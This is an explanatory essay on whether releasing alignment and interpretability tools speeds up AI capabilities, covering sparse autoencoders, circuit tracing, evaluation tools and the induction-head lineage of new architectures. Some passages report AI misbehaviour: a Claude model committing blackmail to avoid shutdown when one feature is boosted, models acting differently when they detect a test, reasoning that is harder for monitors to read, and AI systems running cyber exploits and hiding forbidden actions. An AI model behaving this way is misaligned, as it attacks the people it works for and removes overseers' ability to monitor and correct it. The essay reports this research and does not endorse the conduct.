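# Publishing AI alignment tools without advancing AI capabilities

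## What separates a safety release from a capability release?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Like other computer scientists, alignment researchers publish papers, code, and datasets, along with the trained components they use to look inside a model. Anyone can read or download these, including the companies that build the most powerful models, and some of the work helps those companies make their models stronger. The question of what to publish has no simple answer, because the same release often advances both alignment and capabilities.

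"Capabilities" here means both what an AI system can do and the research that makes it do more, or do the same with fewer resources. "Alignment tooling" means the software, datasets and trained components people use to inspect, test or steer a model so that it behaves as intended. Much of this tooling comes from mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, contrasts it with black-box methods, which work only on a model's outputs.

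A technology is dual-use when it serves both its intended purpose and one that raises risk. In this debate, the risky purpose is mostly making models more capable. Interpretability findings can also help someone weaken a model's safeguards, and the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models concedes in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) that the field still lacks sufficient protection against misuse.

A capability externality is an unintended contribution to AI capabilities from safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* as part of a warning that naive attempts to advance safety can backfire. In economics, an externality is a side effect on people outside a transaction. Safety work can likewise affect people outside the research by changing the pace of AI.

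### What each kind of release hands over

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bad science is therefore a separate problem, and better findings can be more hazardous.

He also sorts these hazards by the form in which the information is shared. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be dangerous even without details, because a skilled developer may be able to fill them in. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to prompt others to try it. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also add risk, by telling people where to look. AI releases carry all of these hazards in different proportions.

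In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind released a collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of language models with open weights, which means anyone can download the learned numbers that make up the model and run or modify it. While a language model reads text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers called activations. A person can learn almost nothing from looking at that list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, in the hope that each remaining entry stands for something a person can name.

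Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the two halves. An encoder turns the activations $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, into $M$ feature strengths, where $M$ is much larger than $n$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The function $\sigma$ zeroes every entry that falls below a learned threshold. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

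Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second counts the non-zero entries, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each one is penalized. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a learned feature, which is a direction in the model's internal space. The autoencoders that *Qwen-Scope* provides for an 8-billion-parameter model turn 4,096 numbers into about 65,000, of which at most 50 or 100 are non-zero at once.

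That formula doesn't reward the language model for answering better, and the autoencoder doesn't change the model's weights. If researchers insert the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model, the model's predictions generally get worse, and Lieberum and colleagues grade their autoencoders by how much worse. The autoencoder by itself therefore adds nothing to what Gemma 2 can do, and any capability gain has to come from how people use it.

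| What goes out | In the Gemma 2 case | What the recipient can then do |
|---|---|---|
| An idea | Sparse features may match human concepts | Decide the approach is worth trying and work out the details |
| A paper | Equations, training settings, test results | Rebuild the method on any model they hold |
| Code | The program that trains the autoencoders | Skip most of the engineering, and alter the method |
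| A dataset | Text, or the activations recorded from it | Train or test their own tools on the same material |
| A trained tool | The learned features | Inspect and steer that model at once, without paying for the training |
| Model weights | Gemma 2 itself | Run, study or retrain the model for purposes of their own |

Releasing a sparse autoencoder can mean publishing the paper, the training code, the learned features, the underlying model, or some combination. These differ a lot in the resources they take to make and in how widely they spread.

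The paper is the part of the release that transfers most easily to other models. Lieberum and colleagues give the learning rate, the batch size, the starting value of the threshold and even the disk speed the training needs, and a competent team could apply most of this to a model unrelated to Gemma. Training code transfers almost as easily and saves more work. The 2024 paper describes an in-house codebase and mentions one open-source piece of it, a library called Mishax that adapts the code to new Gemma models. For the later version built on Gemma 3, the documentation page for Google's *Gemma Scope* offers code, weights and a tutorial.

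The learned features take the most resources to produce. The main 2024 release contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features between them. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still calls a comprehensive set for large models highly resource-intensive. The features are also the least portable part of the release, because each autoencoder fits one layer of one model. Lieberum and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the raw Gemma 2 also work fairly well on its chat version, but a company building an unrelated model cannot simply reuse them.

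This seems to favour releasing trained features. A university group that could never afford the training gains a great deal, while a rich developer gains only something it could have made itself, and only for somebody else's model. But the licence doesn't stop commercial developers from benefiting, because Google DeepMind released the features under CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use.

The underlying model, Gemma 2, has a separate, custom licence. It provides most of the package's capability, but it was already public, so it would be a mistake to count its abilities against the autoencoders. If a safety team publishes a new and stronger model so that others can study it, however, the weights are part of the release and their capabilities count.

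### Differential technological development

A rule against publishing anything that might help capabilities would block almost all useful safety work. Most people in this debate instead turn to differential technological development, a principle the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. The explainer *Differential technological development* quotes his 2019 version, which is to slow down harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential), and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. According to *Differential progress*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the idea, Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing down technology as a whole.

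What counts under this principle is the order in which things arrive. Suppose a release brings a working protective method forward by $\Delta_s$ months and the dangerous capability it protects against forward by $\Delta_c$ months. The protection's head start then changes by

$$\Delta_s - \Delta_c$$

which is positive whenever the ratio $\Delta_s / \Delta_c$ is above one. Take some invented numbers. Tool A speeds up safety by six months and capabilities by one. Tool B speeds up capabilities by only a week and does nothing for safety. Anyone who looks at the capability benefit alone will publish B and sit on A. But A buys five months of extra protection, and B loses a week. This is the reasoning behind asking for a good ratio of safety benefit to capability benefit, and Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar request when they ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities.

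The ratio of safety benefit to capability benefit can mislead because the safety benefit may never arrive. Lieberum and colleagues call sparse autoencoders an immature technique, with many open problems to solve before anyone can use them to, say, prevent deception by AI agents. Developers are more likely to pick up a capability benefit promptly, because customers are waiting to pay for it. The ratio also leaves out the time governments need to prepare. If dangerous systems arrive a month sooner, governments have a month less to prepare for them, however well the technical safety work is going. Finally, the ratio doesn't measure the size of the benefit, so a release with a high ratio can still be too small to matter.

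### How safety work makes models stronger

A safety release can raise capabilities by at least four routes. The most direct is an insight that suggests a better architecture. Interpretability researchers work out how a network performs some task, and a designer then builds a network that performs it better or more efficiently. The most common example is H3, an architecture whose designers drew on earlier findings about induction heads. These are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predict that the token that followed it will follow again. In the Gemma case, the open problems that Lieberum and colleagues list for other researchers include how the model does addition and what actually happens when it reasons step by step. Good answers would plausibly interest anyone designing the next model. A paper alone can convey such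 an insight, so withholding the code and the trained features would do little to stop it from spreading.

Sometimes a safety method is itself a capability improvement. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. *Qwen-Scope: Turning Sparse Features into Development Tools for Large Language Models* reports a smaller example that uses sparse autoencoders. Qwen models sometimes slipped into Chinese while answering in another language, so the team found the features tied to Chinese and added a training penalty for activating them at the wrong time. The share of responses with such slips fell from 0.81% to 0.22% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.96% to 0.66% in an 8-billion-parameter one. It is hard to see how anyone could separate alignment from product quality here.

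The same team also tried to reduce endless repetition, where a model gets stuck in a loop. They used repetition features to make the model loop on purpose, then used reinforcement learning to train it to avoid those outputs. Looping dropped sharply in all three models they tried. Scores on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points, while the same training without the features changed them by −0.3 to +1.1 points. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell in all three models, by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The team concludes that the method does not uniformly improve general capability, which seems right. They had first tried to steer the model towards better answers, which proved much harder because steering alone could not produce correct multi-step reasoning. On this evidence, the features are good for fixing particular faults, but not for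 raising general capability.

Tools also save developers time, even if no finding is ever built into a model. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), its announcement of the Gemma Scope tools for Gemma 3, Google DeepMind invites researchers to debug unexpected model behaviour and to audit and debug AI agents. These are safety tasks, but they are also routine work for a product team whose agent is broken.

Training data shows the same overlap. *Qwen-Scope* mixed 4,000 existing safety examples with 4,000 synthetic ones written to trigger chosen features. A model trained on this mix distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with 77.75% accuracy, compared with 71.75% after training on 8,000 existing examples and 78.75% after training on 120,000. The method needs far less data to reach similar accuracy, and nothing obvious limits it to safety data. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder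 features to get better results from less data in instruction-tuning, the general training that turns a raw model into one that does what users ask.

The last way a safety tool can advance capabilities is through markets and people. Google DeepMind hopes its tools will speed up fixes for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), hallucinations (confident falsehoods) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Businesses have good reason to hesitate over a model with those faults. A developer that fixes them can sell to more customers, then spend the money on a bigger model. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that designers are more likely to include safety features when they are cheaper. That is a gain for safety, but the lower cost also makes the product easier to ship.

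Publication also draws people into the field. The first Gemma Scope came with a tutorial and an interactive demo. Someone who learns to analyze a language model's internals for safety reasons gains skills that a capabilities team would pay for. Others will come from capabilities work and stay in safety. Nobody can track the later careers of a tutorial's readers, so any estimate of the net effect is mostly guesswork.

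## Which alignment tools have been released, and what was kept back?

Developers have released many alignment tools, and how useful each one is to outsiders depends mostly on the model access it requires. Tools that only send prompts and read replies work on nearly any model, including closed ones like Anthropic's Claude, which outsiders can query but not download. Tools that read activations require the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on Claude.

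### Testing a model from outside

In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, released Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the code. Researchers write the tasks and scoring rules, and the software runs them on any model they can access.

Petri automates more of the work. An "auditor" model simulates a range of scenarios for the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for behaviors such as deception, sycophancy or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic open-sourced Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also gave AISI a pre-release version for the institute's own testing of Sonnet 4.5.

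In May 2026 Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and also maintains Inspect (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI lab so that people elsewhere would accept its results as neutral. That is a sensible reason, but it concerns the tool's credibility rather than whether releasing it could advance capabilities.

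The handover came with a third version of Petri, which connects to Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic. Petri checks many behaviours broadly, while Bloom examines a few chosen ones in depth. Models can often detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so a new Petri add-on called Dish runs the test with the model's real system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it) and real scaffold (the software around the model that helps it carry out tasks). The developer of a closed product has both, but an outsider may have neither, so the developer can run a more realistic test than anyone else, even though the tool doesn't need the model's weights.

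None of these tools comes with a "safety research only" condition. Under the usual definition of open source, a licence can't forbid particular uses, so a developer who wants to call a tool open source can't limit it to safety research. Someone could use an automated auditor to find situations in which a model helps with harmful requests, then exploit them instead of reporting them.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard differs from the other releases because it is itself a language model. OpenAI published it in October 2025 in two sizes, with open weights and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A developer gives it a written content policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI built it from its gpt-oss models, which anyone could download, so most of its general ability was already public.

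### Reading a model from inside

Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders, shows how much a developer can release when the underlying model is also open. Other people have since released many more autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, lists some for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. One researcher, David Chanin, is listed as the source of sets for three of those four families, so trained features evidently no longer have to come from a big company.

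All four of those families have open weights, so anyone who runs the models can get the activations that an autoencoder takes as input. A service that returns only text doesn't provide activations, and an autoencoder can't be used without them.

The same limit applies to circuit tracing, probably the most ambitious interpretability method Anthropic has open-sourced. The company published two papers on it on 27 March 2025, according to the dates in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of the interpretability team's feed. It released the code on 29 May. Anthropic says in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that understanding of AI lags far behind progress in capabilities, and that it wants more people to be able to study what happens inside language models. Two members of its Fellows program wrote the library, called circuit-tracer, and Decode Research, the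 organization behind Neuronpedia, built a web interface. The first examples used Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, both small open-weights models.

### Circuit tracing, step by step

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to explain why a model produced a particular output. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to show how the code works.

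**Replace.** Much of a language model's computation happens in blocks of artificial neurons called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). These neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to many concepts. The library therefore pairs the model with a set of transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, $y$. It approximates the MLP using parts that a person may be able to name. Its prediction, $\hat{y}$, is never perfect, so the method keeps the difference, $y - \hat{y}$, as an "error node". Nobody can interpret this node, but adding it to the prediction gives the MLP's actual output.

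**Attribute.** Next, the software works out which features influence which. A transformer is full of operations that don't simply add up, such as attention, which decides how much each word draws on the others. Circuit tracing freezes these at the values they took on this prompt. What remains is a sum:

$$p_t = c_t + \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the signal reaching feature $t$ before its threshold, and $c_t$ is a constant. Each $A_{s \to t}$ is the direct effect of one earlier item $s$, which can be a word of the prompt, another feature or an error node. One backward pass through the network gives every term in the sum exactly. An older approach switched off each active feature in turn and reran the model, so a prompt with 10,000 active features needed 10,000 runs.

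The library starts from the most likely next words, either the top ten or enough to cover 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer. It then works backwards to the prompt, producing an attribution graph, a diagram of arrows from the words of the prompt through the features to the answer.

The full graph is too dense to read, so the user prunes it by choosing what share of the total influence to keep, and the software drops the weakest parts. In their example code, Hanna and colleagues keep 80% for the features and 95% for the arrows. A person then looks at the texts that activate each remaining feature most strongly, names the feature, and groups features that seem to do the same thing.

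**Intervene.** At this point the graph is only a hypothesis. To test it, the researcher sets a feature to a new value, runs the model again and looks at what changes. If, according to the graph, a group of features produces the answer "basketball", turning them off should make that answer less likely. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong.

That last step matters. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model the colour of grass and found two features that both responded to "green". The texts that activated them looked alike, and so did the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. This second feature had more to do with green as a hexadecimal colour code. When they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue.

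They then built ten groups of such lookalikes, each with three to five features of which only one affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On their scale, zero is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5. When Opus saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. When it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to, its score improved to 0.355. Ten groups isn't many, and the team picked features that were hard to tell apart, but the results still show that a convincing label is weak evidence about what a feature does.

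The method also freezes attention, so it often misses features that explain why the model attended to one word over another. If most of the influence in a graph runs through error nodes, the graph may leave out the important part of the mechanism.

### The same method on Claude

To load a model in circuit-tracer, the user enters the model's name on Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, and the name of a repository with transcoders for it. Claude can't be loaded this way because neither the model nor transcoders for it have been released for download.

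| Step | Outsider with Gemma-2-2b | Outsider with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Downloads the model and its transcoders | Has neither the weights nor the transcoders |
| Attribute | Traces any prompt | Cannot trace a new prompt |
| Prune | Chooses what to keep and labels the features | Can browse finished graphs that Anthropic has shared |
| Intervene | Changes any feature and reruns the model | Cannot run the test |

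The tools in the left-hand column need very little equipment. Hanna and colleagues got the library working on models of up to 14 billion parameters, small models run on Google's free Colab service, and Neuronpedia's web page requires no code. Neuronpedia announced that a later version added Gemma 3. The transcoders for Gemma 2 come from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project, so an outsider who traces a circuit in that model is using Anthropic's method with Google's model and transcoders.

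The most striking findings are in the right-hand column. Anthropic's March 2025 announcement, which SoylentNews reposted as *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, covers a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found that Claude thinks of possible rhymes before it writes a line of poetry, and that it sometimes makes up a chain of reasoning to fit a user's hint. A user's post on OpenAI's community forum, *Anthropic open-sources AI thought-tracing microscope tool for graphing internal layers and meanings*, mentions that Neuronpedia has graphs for Haiku alongside those for Gemma. Outsiders can therefore look at some of the evidence, but they can't change a feature to test whether the explanation holds. The lookalike features show how much they lose without that test.

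Withholding features matters more when the finding is about safety. Goel and colleagues put Claude Haiku 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant is about to be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Haiku usually recognized the setup as a test and refused. When the researchers strengthened one feature related to desperation, it committed the blackmail, while none of the similar-looking candidates had that effect. They describe the features but offer none for download, so outsiders have to trust the result or look for something similar in another model, and a small open model may not recognize that it is being tested.

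In announcing the library, Anthropic explained why it was making it open but not why it left Claude out. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private because they are its product, and Claude's transcoders would be nearly useless without them. If so, Anthropic didn't need to make a separate decision about the risks of interpretability.

This division is close to backwards as a way of limiting capability externalities, because Anthropic published the parts that can be used on other models and kept the features that fit only Claude. Withholding only the code wouldn't have achieved much either, because others could implement the method from the paper. No public implementation existed when Hanna and colleagues began theirs, but the research group EleutherAI released another open-source version at about the same time. The interpretability company Goodfire also reproduced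 the method on a mechanism it already understood, in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 have mostly kept to the same division. In July its team described the Jacobian lens, a way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, in a paper about Claude. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, and the lens averages these tables over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved on it in October. Some positions add mostly noise, so they sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, computed a table $J_k$ for each cluster, and combined them with learned weights:

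$$J = \sum_k w_k J_k$$

In practice, the weights mostly filter out the bad clusters. The release includes the code, the lenses and an interactive demo, which runs on the open-weights model Qwen3.6-27B.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also worked on an open Qwen model. An ordinary autoencoder produces a separate set of features for every token, which can mean thousands or millions of activations for a short transcript. Der and colleagues instead averaged the activations over each turn of conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. A judge model preferred the new features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, but they were worse at picking out one turn from a set of ten (74%, against 95% for the ordinary features).

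Petri, circuit-tracer, the improved lens and the turn-averaged autoencoder all came out of the Anthropic Fellows program. It would make sense for Anthropic to give fellows projects on open models, since they can then publish everything without exposing Claude, but the pattern may also be chance.

### When the weights are not enough

Researchers can't answer some questions about a model from its weights alone. If a model starts helping with requests that it used to refuse, for example, a researcher with the weights can perhaps find the features involved. But the cause lies in the training data, which many developers who release weights keep private.

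Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, releases its Olmo 3 models with the training recipes, checkpoints saved during training, a standard set of evaluations, and Dolci, the dataset for preference training. In preference training, the developer shows the model pairs of answers, one marked as better and the other as worse. Dolci has hundreds of thousands of pairs, so nobody can read through them and predict their overall effect.

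Goodfire used all of this to develop what it calls predictive data debugging. According to Ai2's September 2026 description, the method predicts which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or weaken before a full training run. Goodfire first tried it on a known fault in Olmo. Preference training had made the model more capable in general, but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual pairs in Dolci in which the preferred answer leaned towards complying and the rejected one towards refusing. It then altered the data and measured whether the model became safer without losing its other gains.

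The method also revealed changes that nobody had thought to look for. For example, preference training had made Olmo more willing to comply with a cluster of prompts asking for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This is a decent argument for a method that doesn't need a list of behaviours to test, since no one would have included this one.

Ai2 has an interest in showing that its openness is useful, so its account deserves some caution, but its central point is hard to dispute. Leon Bergen of Goodfire said the team could change one part of the pipeline and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints, so it didn't have to guess which part had caused a difference. Nobody outside Anthropic could do this for Claude, even with a free copy of Goodfire's software.

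That openness also carries a risk, because the package that made the study possible is a complete set of instructions for building a capable language model. Whether releasing it speeds up the leading companies depends on how much of the method they already know. It probably helps less experienced developers more than anything in a typical interpretability paper does.

### Tools for sale

Goodfire is a company that publishes research and also sells tools, including one called Silico. Unlike an open-source project, a seller can choose its customers and write conditions into the contract, which could in principle keep a risky tool out of the wrong hands. But the natural customers for software that explains and fixes models are the companies building them, so selling a tool may exclude independent safety researchers more effectively than it excludes capability developers.

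Ownership can also change. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or a partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. OpenAI's chief executive was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who argues that most neurons in large language models each represent one central concept and can be read directly. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the work a solid contribution that is overstated in some ways. Cammarata's evidence includes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, again an open-weights model. If he is right, researchers will have less need for expensive autoencoders and transcoders, and access to the weights will matter even more.

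### Anthropic's turn towards near-term work

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly pursued the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the previous year it had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems it could solve directly.

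One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what a model writes may be becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning goes unwritten, developers need monitors that examine the model's activations. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Someone has to find out why, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

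Lindsey lists "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" among the growing needs, and points to Anthropic's published investigations of recent incidents. Lindsey makes a case for publishing findings but does not commit to releasing the monitors and features that produced them.

The shift could widen the gap between what Anthropic can check and what outsiders can. A general method for breaking networks into parts works nearly as well on Gemma or Qwen as on Claude, so a fellow can develop it on an open model and release it. But an investigation of why Claude attacked a real system has to use Claude. Anthropic can publish its conclusions in detail, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis unless the company gives them access.

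## Has published interpretability research made AI systems more capable?

Published interpretability research has helped some people design better models, but the known gains are small, and it's hard to show that any of them required the research. The best-documented case starts with Anthropic's work on induction heads and continues with a series of new architectures, most of them from overlapping teams at Stanford.

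People who cite these cases tend to conflate three claims: that an analysis came before an improvement, that the designers credit the analysis, and that they wouldn't have found the improvement without it. The first two are fairly easy to show, but the third, which matters most for deciding what to publish, is much harder.

### What induction heads do

Consider this puzzle:

a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a → ?

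Each letter is followed by its own number, so the answer is 2. Researchers call this task associative recall. A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can solve it with two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each token with the token before it, so the "2" is marked as coming after "a". When the model reaches the last "a", the later head, called the induction head, finds the "2" by this mark and makes "2" a more likely next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model never saw together in training.

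In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. Their stated motive was safety. They followed 34 Transformers through training and found that induction heads formed at the same point as a sharp improvement in in-context learning. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, switching off the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

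The finding has held up reasonably well since. The 2025 paper *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports a test in which researchers switched off every induction head in three language models. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on an artificial sequence task, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

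### How H3 used the finding

Nine months after the Anthropic paper, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, put the same kind of puzzle to work on a different problem. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model avoids this by carrying a fixed-size summary forward from token to token:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

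Here $u_i$ is the current input, $x_i$ is the summary, $y_i$ is the output, and training determines the four matrices. These models need less computation than Transformers on long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on two toy tasks. One was associative recall. The other, which they named after induction heads, required the model to recall what had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence.

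| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

From the two failures they concluded that existing state space models lacked two abilities: storing a token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to supply both:

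$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\mathrm{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are three learned versions of the input, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. In the puzzle above, the "shift" part is a short memory of the last few tokens. When the layer reads "2", that memory still holds "a", so the multiplication passes the "2" to the "diagonal" part. The "diagonal" part can store it for the rest of the sequence. At the final "a", multiplying by $Q$ outputs the "2". The layer gets the same answer as the pair of attention heads without comparing every token with every other.

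The design also closed most of the gap between state space models and Transformers on real text. Perplexity is roughly how many equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, a 125-million-parameter H3 model scored 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a Transformer and 24.0 and 24.9 for the earlier state space models.

The result that drew attention came from a hybrid with two attention layers and H3 everywhere else, which scored 19.6 and beat the Transformer. Fu and colleagues also report a score of 19.8 for a hybrid with Gated State Spaces, the model that had done worst on the toy tasks. So at least at this size, most of the H3 hybrid's lead over the Transformer didn't depend on the new layer.

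They then trained hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity (lower is better) of 5.4 on the Pile, a big public text dataset, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it averaged 56.8% without worked examples, compared with GPT-Neo's 54.6%. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a Transformer. FlashConv, a faster way to run the computation on graphics chips that is unrelated to interpretability, helped make these models practical to train.

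The Anthropic paper came first, and Fu and colleagues cite it as the reason to think these tasks matter. The evidence that they needed it is weaker. Associative recall is much older than induction heads, and they cite a 2016 paper for the task itself, so someone trying to improve state space models could have used it anyway. The Anthropic paper added a reason to pick this toy task over all the others.

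### Hyena's acknowledgement

H3 still needed those two attention layers to beat a Transformer. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) set out to remove them in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They made associative recall harder by using longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and added tasks such as counting and arithmetic. They describe the evaluation as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". At a fixed sequence length, the ranking of architectures on these tasks matched their ranking on the Pile. This helped the designers because each toy task took a few minutes at most, while training a language model takes far longer.

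Hyena replaces attention with long convolutions and multiplications. The convolutions use learned filters to mix information across the whole text, and the multiplications let the input control the mixing. At 355 million parameters, Hyena reached a perplexity of 9.2 on the Pile, compared with 9.1 for a GPT-style Transformer. Poli and colleagues report that Hyena took 20% less computation to train, although the totals they list give a figure closer to 18%. For their smaller pair of models, the difference was under 1%. On texts of 64,000 tokens, the Hyena operator ran 100 times faster than an optimized version of attention.

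In the post announcing the work, also called *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), the team wrote that it "would not have been possible without" several earlier advances, including "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". They cited Olsson and colleagues and two other papers for that research.

Interpretability is the last of three items in that sentence, after earlier long-sequence models, including H3, and new ways to build long convolutions. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post that discusses both papers as a warning to safety researchers, quotes the sentence without the other two items, which makes the debt to interpretability look bigger than it was. Acknowledgements are also usually generous, so although the sentence reads like the counterfactual claim, it can't establish that claim the way a controlled experiment could.

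### The gain shrinks

By the end of 2023 it was clear that the toy tasks had been too easy. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models on the same data in *Zoology* and found that architectures like H3 and Hyena still performed worse than attention. At around 360 million parameters, attention had a perplexity of 9.44 on the Pile (lower is better), compared with 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3. Their Transformer baseline was a stronger, Llama-style model, so Hyena's earlier near-tie with GPT may have been partly due to a weak baseline.

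To find the tokens responsible, they then picked out those that completed a pair seen earlier in the same text, excluding pairs that were common in training. These made up 6.4% of all tokens but explained 82% of the gap on average. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. Hyena was therefore bad at associative recall in real text, even though its designers had tuned the architecture on associative recall.

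This is because the original puzzle has only one question, at a fixed place, and uses a small vocabulary. Real text requires many such lookups at once, at unpredictable distances. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed a version with several questions per sequence, called multi-query associative recall. They reached what is probably the most useful finding in this line of work by sorting a model's errors, without looking inside the network. They also trace associative recall in machine learning back to 1969.

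In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) used the harder task to design BASED, which combines a low-compute approximation of attention over the whole text with exact attention over a small window, for instance the last 64 tokens. They also proved that any model with a running summary can solve the task perfectly only if the summary grows in proportion to the length of the text.

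At 1.3 billion parameters, BASED beat Mamba, the strongest competing model without attention, by an average of 6.2 points on three tests that need recall. On one of these, which involves extracting facts from documents, BASED scored 24.4%, Mamba 12.9% and a Transformer 73.2%, but BASED generated text about 24 times faster than the Transformer. In the same comparison, a 360-million-parameter H3 model without attention layers scored 0.6% on the document test, while the equivalent Transformer scored 58%.

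### Mamba and the hybrids of 2025 and 2026

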